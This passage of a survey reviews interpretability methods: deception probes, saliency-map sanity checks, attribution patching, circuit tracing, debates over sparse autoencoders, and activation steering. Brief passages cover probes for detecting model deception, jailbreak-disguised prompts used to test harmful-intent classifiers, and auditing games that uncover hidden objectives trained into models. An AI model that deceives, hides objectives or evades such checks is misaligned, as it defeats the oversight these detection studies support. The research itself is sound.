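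The control-task objection also applies to probes for deception. People can reliably label requests for help with a cyberattack by reading them, but they have no such check for whether a model is trying to deceive, so researchers train probes on lies they have instructed a model to tell or on characters it is playing. The probe may then learn to recognise the instructions, the style or the role-play, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned to recognise words. If the model does not depend on the direction the probe reads, training that penalises a high score could also erase the signal and leave the deception intact. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that removing the direction stops the model from deceiving, and the detection scores published so far do not measure that.

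## Gradient attribution after the saliency sanity checks

Experiments on image classifiers cast doubt on some gradient-based attribution methods a year before Hewitt and Liang ran similar experiments on probes, using random labels. By 2023 researchers were using gradients to search language models for the components behind a behaviour.

### Gradients and saturated functions

An image classifier gives each possible label a score S. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score with respect to the input, ∂S/∂x, which has one number per pixel.

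The gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose the score depends on the brightness x of one pixel through f(x) = min(2x, 1), so it rises until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. If x is 0.8, the gradient is zero and the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, yet turning the pixel black would cut the score from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, doesn't help, because 0.8 × 0 is 0.

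*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed *integrated gradients* as a remedy. The researcher picks a reference input x̄, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ S′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the example, with a black reference, the gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the line and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is what the pixel added to the score. With many pixels, the attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the reference. But the result depends on the reference. With a grey reference of brightness 0.5, the same pixel's attribution is zero.

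### Randomising the weights or the labels

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers often judged maps by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker requirement than correctness, that a map should change when the model it explains changes.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the new maps with the originals. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

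| Method | How it produces a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the score at each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average gradients | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
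| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients along a line from a reference image | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each step back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

Maps from guided backpropagation did not change even after the team randomised every layer. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. A map can therefore outline a bird neatly without giving any information about why the classifier recognised it.

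The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1. With trained weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2, the products are 0, 0, 3 and −2. With random weights of −1, 4, −2 and 1, they are 0, 0, −2 and 1. If signs are ignored, the same two pixels stand out in the same order, but their signs have reversed. The real networks behaved similarly. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation with the original map, computed with signs, fell to zero almost immediately.

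Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed could not help with tasks such as debugging a model. They described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accurately reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM clearly failed. But the shorter claim that saliency maps failed their sanity checks is wrong, because the plain gradient map passed.

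### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images in the sanity checks. Each MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights the digit, as a correct map would. Similar maps from the trained and untrained networks would then be due to the task, not a fault in the method.

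They built tasks where the right map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. For the trained network, maps from guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both pictures. Both methods therefore depend on the model's weights in at least some tasks.

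Yona and Greenfeld's result weakens the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But they tested only two methods, on artificial tasks, and compared the maps by eye. A method that gives nearly the same map with trained and random weights is still of little use for debugging an ordinary classifier.

Binder, Weber and colleagues criticised how researchers compare saliency maps in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A common similarity measure depends on how the pixels of two images vary together, so two maps of pure noise score close to zero. The 2018 test treats a low score as good, so a useless noisy map can do better than an informative one. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may help them pass.

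Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Features that the lower layers ignore remain irrelevant whatever the later layers do. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a randomised layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 labels remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much either. This argument is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps did not change even then.

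The study had started from a different test. The team blurred the 30 regions that each map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. This may be because blurring removes edges, which guided backpropagation tends to highlight. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the blurred pictures are also unlike anything in the training data.

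Neither reply rejects the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no test but not use it to rank the methods that pass. They also warned that researchers often choose or discard a method based on this test alone, which its results can't justify.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

For components inside a language model, researchers can define what an attribution should measure before they calculate it. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in and one asking the same about Beijing. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the model becomes much less likely to answer "Spain", that component mattered to the answer.

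Each swap needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind calculated in *AtP* that, on a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could swap.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all the swaps at once. Let L be a measure of the model's answer, and let a be a component's activation, with the value a₁ on the first prompt and a₂ on the second. For a small change, a function is close to a straight line:

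L(a₂) ≈ L(a₁) + (a₂ − a₁) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient is the one at a₁. Subtracting L(a₁) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the swap:

estimated effect = (a₂ − a₁) · ∂L/∂a

One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The formula is the same as gradient × input, except that it uses the difference between two activations instead of a pixel's brightness. Engineers had already used such estimates in 2016 and 2017, before the sanity checks, to decide which parts of a network to remove.

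*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components to find *circuits*, the small sets of connections responsible for a particular task. Averaged over the paper's tasks, the method recovered circuits better than all the existing automated methods, which use most of their compute to run the swaps.

### Known errors and their corrections

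Attribution patching has the same saturation problem. In the pixel example, suppose the activation is 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. Replacing the first activation with the second changes the output from 1 to 0.2, an effect of −0.8. The gradient at 0.8 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, and the researcher misses an important component. Starting from the second prompt, it estimates an effect of 1.4 when the true effect is 0.8. Averaging the gradient between the two values, as integrated gradients does, gives the right answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to attribution patching to find more faithful circuits.

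Kramár and colleagues found that saturation often made gradient attribution miss the effects of attention components, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. An attention weight near its maximum hardly responds to a small change in its inputs but may respond strongly when they are replaced entirely. Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Applying it to all attention components takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

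A second error arises when a component affects the output in two opposing ways. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. The team's remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimates, and averages their absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the opposing effect reveals the direct effect. The corrected method, AtP\*, combines the two changes.

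The team then checked the estimates by swapping activations, starting with the highest-scoring components. This finds false positives, components that look important but are not. It can't find false negatives far down the list, so they also swapped random groups of the remaining components and calculated how large a missed effect could plausibly be. As in an equivalence test, they assumed that a large effect was present and tested whether the data ruled it out.

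On models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of the alternatives, and the corrections improved it further. The method did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text snippets than on matched prompts. The team tested whether it ranked components correctly, not whether it estimated the size of their effects. They also expected it to be less reliable for whole layers, because larger changes are less likely to have linear effects.

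Even a real swap is an imperfect standard, because the measured effect will understate a component's usual contribution if later components compensate for the change.

### Exact attributions in a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a substitute for the network in which contributions between components add up exactly, rather than approximating the whole network linearly.

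A language model alternates attention layers with blocks of neurons. The team trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of those blocks using features that are mostly inactive. For each prompt, they froze two other sources of non-linearity, the attention patterns and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations, at their values in the real model. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original blocks' output.

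Each feature's input is now a plain sum. A source feature s contributes to a target feature t the amount

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the fixed weight of all the paths between them. If one source contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, a second contributes 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 and an error term contributes 0.3, the target's input is exactly 2.8. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer. The team prunes it, typically cutting the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

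The attributions are exact for the substitute, but it matches the real model's output on that prompt only because of the error terms. Without the error terms and the freezing, a substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The team therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handled the last digit and others estimated the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as the correct answer and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92.

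Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature affected the second. The substitute predicted the effects of a change well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

These tests were lenient in two ways. The team usually tried several ranges of layers for each change and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns frozen during the tests, so they could not detect mistakes this caused. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention patterns makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For example, when asked which of three options is the year the Second World War ended, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945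 as correct.

Other groups have since adopted the method. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes the graphs and lets users test them by changing features. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same freezing to models that process images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares graphs for 86 targets in an image generator with the behaviour of the original model.

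### Checking the estimates

Recent work on attribution patching has borrowed more from the older image methods. *Relevance patching*, a 2025 variant described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how gradients are calculated, following a technique developed for explaining classifiers. Guided backpropagation also altered the gradient calculation, but researchers had no agreed way to tell whether its maps were right. With relevance patching, they can check each score by making the swap and measuring the effect that the score estimates.

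Researchers commonly judge a circuit by removing the rest of the network and measuring how far the model's predictions move. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), calculating the attributions with the same distance measure optimises directly for the quantity used to judge the circuit. This makes the test less independent, so a good result gives less assurance that the circuit would hold up under another kind of intervention.

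How well attribution patching works also depends on the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find the neurons that support different tasks and reports that the method comes close to the best results on a public benchmark for locating circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) diagnoses the method's errors and offers a second-order correction to its linear estimate.

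*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with real swaps in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089 (p = 0.49). Together, these figures imply about 60 comparisons, enough to make a strong underlying correlation unlikely. When the researchers changed the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the real swaps had a negative effect.

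## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of baseline and task

Researchers can check an attribution score by making the swap whose effect it estimates, but they have no such check for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. Many have therefore compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the results depend heavily on which task and method they choose. After several disappointing comparisons, a team at Google DeepMind moved away from basic SAE research in March 2025. It is still unsettled whether the team's verdict was premature.

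### The objective

An SAE works on the activations x that one layer of a model produces for one token. Its *encoder* calculates how strongly each item in a dictionary applies, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activations by adding up the items at those strengths:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights and b and c are lists of constants, all of which the SAE learns. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list z holds one strength per item, each column of D is an item's direction in the space of activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary often has at least 16 times as many items as x has numbers. Training minimises

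loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term adds up the squared errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x using many items at once, and none of them would need to correspond to a concept. A higher λ leaves fewer items active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

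Neither term measures whether an item means anything. Researchers assume that a passage of text involves only a few of the many concepts a model knows, so they hope the sparsest accurate reconstruction will use the model's own concepts. To find out what an item stands for, they look at the texts that activate it most and usually have a language model write the label.

The penalty also makes the strengths too low. Suppose x consists of a single item, with a direction of length one, at strength 3, and λ is 1. An exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 3 = 3. Lowering the strength to 2.5 reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. An item with a true strength below 0.5 disappears. Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active items directly. TopK, for example, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

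### From word vectors to language models

The method is older than today's language models. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied *sparse coding*, which has much the same objective but no encoder, to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. They rewrote each vector as a longer list of mostly zeros, and the new vectors did better than the originals on standard tests. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its different meanings. Sparse coding could approximately recover those meanings from about 2,000 shared components. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT's activations.

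Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew quickly after 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out the *superposition* hypothesis, that neural networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. In 2023 two groups, one at Anthropic, trained SAEs on small language models and found features that responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Kantamneni and colleagues listed eight SAE designs published within 15 months.

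The early papers reported successes, so a negative verdict doesn't explain the delay, which probably had several causes. The evidence for them is circumstantial. Faruqui and colleagues wanted better word vectors, and after 2018 models such as BERT made fixed word vectors much less important. Researchers who wanted to look inside the new models usually had a concept in mind, and a probe was an easier way to look for it. The superposition hypothesis later gave them a reason to expect that single neurons would stay hard to interpret. A dictionary with thousands of items is also of little use until someone labels them, and researchers only began using language models to write such labels in 2023.

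### The DeepMind comparison

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can give weight to every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training examples that don't hold in new data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features has fewer ways to do this, so the team expected it to keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

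They trained probes to recognise harmful intent on 4,046 prompts, made up of harmful requests from a public benchmark and ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, including role-play instructions. They also included innocent requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of innocent request. The probes read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

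The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single dictionary item could do the task well, even on the training prompts. Probes that combined between 5 and 20 items nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Smith and colleagues then checked whether their SAEs were at fault. They had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text, without any of the model's replies in conversation, but retraining them on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so any drop in performance had to come from information the SAE had discarded. With the original SAE, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

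The experiment could not show why the SAEs fell short. The team thought the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. But harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would struggle. The labellers may also have relied on their own values to decide which prompts were harmful.

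The comparison was also harder on SAEs than it appears from the scores. The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed that clue and others like it, which probably also helped the linear probe. They acknowledged this but thought they could have found the flaws in other ways.

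The team deprioritised only its attempts to understand and improve SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool and said that other people should still work on them, with less effort on small gains in reconstruction and more on known defects. The team turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting models that reason step by step. Later in 2025 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a second public collection of SAEs and related tools, and several of the same researchers worked on it.

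The team also predicted more broadly that SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to be a game changer soon and "plausibly never will be", and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team based this forecast on the probing experiment, on other groups' failures with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and on the small number of convincing successes.

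### Early gains and better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues, who shared two researchers with the DeepMind team, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of baseline on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, from an ordinary linear probe to small neural networks, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. This tests whether SAEs would help someone who already has good tools and doesn't know in advance which will work best.

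When training data were plentiful, an SAE probe won validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAEs among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Adding a weaker candidate can lead to worse choices because it may win validation narrowly by luck. The team then tried conditions in which a few meaningful features should have been most useful. It used as few as two training examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAEs did not improve results in any of these conditions.

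SAE probes often did worse than linear probes when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Several times, SAEs seemed to have an advantage until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found SAE probes slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while the probes in the 113 tasks read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the whole prompt, those probes won 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The team then built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to weight most heavily. The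 SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so most of their apparent gain had come from reading more text.

The Anthropic researchers had also given their baseline the whole prompt, taking the highest value of each raw activation across it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works poorly, so the original advantage may partly reflect a weak baseline. They could not check this because they did not have Anthropic's data.

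SAEs also helped the team find faults in datasets. One item responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset of grammar judgments labels as correct. Another responded to full stops, which led the team to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. The team later showed that an ordinary linear probe could reveal both faults, but by then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have found the faults without SAEs. On the sentences with wrong grammar labels, the SAE item also matched the corrected labels considerably better than the linear probe did.

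Some choices favoured the baselines. The team tested every method on layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and the baselines could use five kinds of classifier while the SAE probes used one. Kantamneni and colleagues said SAE probes might win with further work, and they called their study a single data point, not a "wholesale critique" of SAEs. They also thought researchers should put as much effort into improving baselines as into improving SAEs.

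### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that in each of the failures the researchers knew the concept in advance, whether they wanted to detect harmful intent, steer a model towards flattery or remove its knowledge of biological weapons. Someone who can name a concept can collect labelled examples of it or ask the model about it. An SAE is then at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. They argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, because SAEs supply a long but manageable list of candidates.

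Their best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Movva and others on generating hypotheses. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts with a measured outcome, such as news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. They picked the SAE features that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling, prompting a language model or running the same procedure without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

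An unreliable item does less harm in this kind of work. An item that responds to only some of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter. The researcher can then label every headline directly and test the idea without the SAE.

The hypothesis study compared SAEs with alternatives, which makes it stronger evidence than most demonstrations. However, it analysed collections of text, so it doesn't show that SAEs reveal how a model works or whether it is safe. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper that relies on it. Peng and colleagues cite a use closer to alignment, in which researchers used SAEs to find that human raters often preferred toxic responses in a dataset for training models.

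Auditing games are a more direct test for alignment. In these games, investigators try to discover a hidden objective that someone has trained into a model. In a discussion under the DeepMind post, Marks, who helped to run one of them, said that SAE-based techniques had at first seemed the best available. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and doesn't look inside the model, then proved to be a good baseline. A baseline had therefore caught up on the kind of task where Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do best, because the investigators didn't know in advance what they were looking for.

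The dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found also complicate the distinction, because nobody had named them beforehand, yet linear probes could expose them too. However, a linear probe needs two labelled groups to compare and gives one direction where an SAE gives many, so it might miss the second or third most important fault. Nobody has yet shown how often that matters.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have also had increasingly good results with known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators. Their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones fits the best-known results of 2025 but doesn't reliably predict which new applications will work.

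Marks was most interested in a case that fits neither category, in which researchers know the concept but have no data that isolate it. He and others trained a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies, on data in which profession and gender always went together. They used SAE features to find and remove the classifier's reliance on gender, without any examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would work on harder cases, but he still thought almost no other technique could address the problem in principle. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since developers could usually create the missing data.

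### What a strong baseline counts against

Marks argued that when a simple baseline does as well as an SAE, researchers should draw two conclusions. First, the task was easier than they thought, so the SAE's success is weaker evidence that SAEs work. Second, tasks on which any interpretability method can beat the alternatives are rarer than they thought, so interpretability as a whole matters less. He thought the auditing game result was almost entirely evidence for the second conclusion, because it showed that people can understand training data without looking inside a model.

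He used the same reasoning to object that the DeepMind experiment counted against interpretability more than against SAEs. A linear probe that only sorts prompts into two groups explains nothing about the model, so he didn't count it as interpretability. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts.

In the same discussion, a member of the DeepMind team replied that if practical usefulness is to justify SAEs, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted a result slightly below the probe's, but said the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The reconstruction test partly supports this reply. It shows that these SAEs lost useful information, but not whether better SAEs would keep it.

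The disagreement also depends on what people expected from SAEs. Some hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could check for dangerous content. They had good reason to be disappointed by the results. Marks had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, with an approximate link to the model's inner workings, so he had to revise his view much less.

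### Known answers and random dictionaries

Since nobody can list the true concepts in a real model, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active items. They measured *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

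In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Yet all four reached an explained variance of about 71%, which researchers might take as a sign of success. In a simpler version where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a variant that limits the average number of active items instead of the number for each input, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

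A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. Earlier mathematical work on sparse coding had already shown that good reconstruction is possible without finding them. However, the large differences between designs suggest that the failure depends partly on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The artificial directions were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in a real model, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be harder.

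Another test, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, resembled the randomisation checks for saliency maps. It compared fully trained SAEs with baseline SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values. On Gemma, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 and 0.72).

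The best of these baselines was only partly random. It started each dictionary direction at a random position and let training move it, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit combines 0.8 of the random start with 0.6 of something learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With the directions frozen, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Probing accuracy still matched the trained SAE's at one setting. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a high probing score is weak evidence of learning.

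Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested individual features. A language model wrote new texts resembling those that had activated a feature, and the study checked whether the feature responded to them. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with clear meanings, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and average performance fell as dictionaries grew. The study may understate the problem because it had to leave out rare features and those that needed long contexts, which removed nearly 80% of its sample.

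In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contribute most to the activations are less interpretable and more often duplicates of one another. An average over all latents hides this, because it counts a rarely active latent as much as a constantly active one. Smith and colleagues made a similar point in 2025 and recommended weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent is active. The problem varies widely between SAEs. The ten most frequently active latents account for a median of 7.8% of the total strength on an input, but for more than 30% in some SAEs.

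### Doubts about the benchmarks

Developers of new SAE designs usually try to show improvement on SAEBench, a public collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training, and running some of them on artificial data with known answers.

Two of the tests failed badly. Both measure the effect of removing the items most closely linked to a concept, and at some settings both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. One ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true answers, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other had an average score of 0.094 at one setting, where two SAEs would have had to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

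The most reliable test, based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, could distinguish very different SAEs but was poor at distinguishing versions of the same design. A similar probing test on the artificial data also saturated too early. At one setting, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79.

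Unreliable benchmarks may have led developers to adopt SAE designs that only looked better and to drop others whose improvements were too small for the tests to detect. Chanin's results therefore weaken claims that SAEs are improving as well as claims that they have stopped improving. They cast less doubt on the finding that linear probes beat SAEs when labelled examples are available, because Kantamneni and colleagues found this across many tasks and the DeepMind team found a large gap in a separate experiment.

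### Why the verdict remains open

The evidence still supports the narrow part of the DeepMind verdict, that when someone can name and label a concept, a linear probe usually takes fewer resources than a sparse autoencoder and works at least as well. The 2026 studies give little reason to expect a sudden reversal. The team's decision to move its own researchers to other work was proportionate, since it rested on several results and the team had said what would change its mind.

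The forecast that SAEs may never transform interpretability is much harder to judge, because it depends largely on discovery, and few studies have compared SAEs with good alternatives on discovery tasks. A fair test would plant several unknown flaws in a model and give teams with and without SAEs the same time and computing power. The auditing games come close, but one task on which semantic search did well is not enough evidence. A DeepMind researcher wrote in the discussion that SAEs might still be useful for generating hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they were better than methods that don't require access to a model's internals or training an SAE first.

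One of the team's conditions for resuming the work was progress on the core defects of SAEs. In its 2025 post, the team welcomed Matryoshka SAEs for reducing *feature absorption*, in which a general item fails to respond because a more specific one has taken its place. But a year later, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the true directions in the artificial data. Researchers will struggle to say whether the condition has been met until they agree on a test that can tell a better SAE from a worse one.

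## Why activation steering has been dismissed and revived several times

The DeepMind team moved away from basic SAE research partly because of other groups' failures to steer models with SAEs. But steering doesn't need an SAE. Since at least 2019, researchers have been changing activations to control what language models write, and confidence in the method has fallen and recovered more than once. Sometimes it recovered because someone found a better way to compute the steering vector. At other times, researchers changed how they measured success, what they compared steering with, or what they wanted to use it for.

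### How to build and apply a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the recipe that several later studies tested. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in their last letter, which picks either the answer that shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, or the opposite answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records the activations a at one layer, and averages the differences over all n pairs:

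v = (1/n) × Σ [a(positive) − a(negative)]

While the model writes a reply, software adds a multiple of v to that layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt:

a′ = a + α × v

The scale α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The team tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a researcher wants the model to write about hair. Two prompts about hair produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the matching prompts about other things produce (2, 2) and (2, 0). The differences are (2, −1) and (4, 3), and their average is v = (3, 1). If later layers add the first activation to the score of the word "hair", steering with α = 1 raises that score by 3 at every position in the text.

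At one position, "hair" is a plausible next word but scores 2 points below the top word. If the model chooses between those two words, it writes "hair" 12% of the time without steering and 73% of the time with α = 1. At the next position, the grammatical word is "was", and "hair" scores 8 points lower. With α = 1, the model still writes "hair" there less than 1% of the time, so the sentence stays grammatical. With α = 4, the boost is 12 points, and the model writes "hair" there 98% of the time. The second activation, which is unrelated to hair, has also moved by 4, and this could distort the text in other ways.

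Real models fail in the same way. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had a Gemma 2 model continue the words "She saw a" while they amplified a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature linked to hair. Weak steering did nothing, moderate steering produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and strong steering produced the word "hair" over and over. Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger multipliers made the text worse, so they used a limited range.

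### From costly searches to a subtraction

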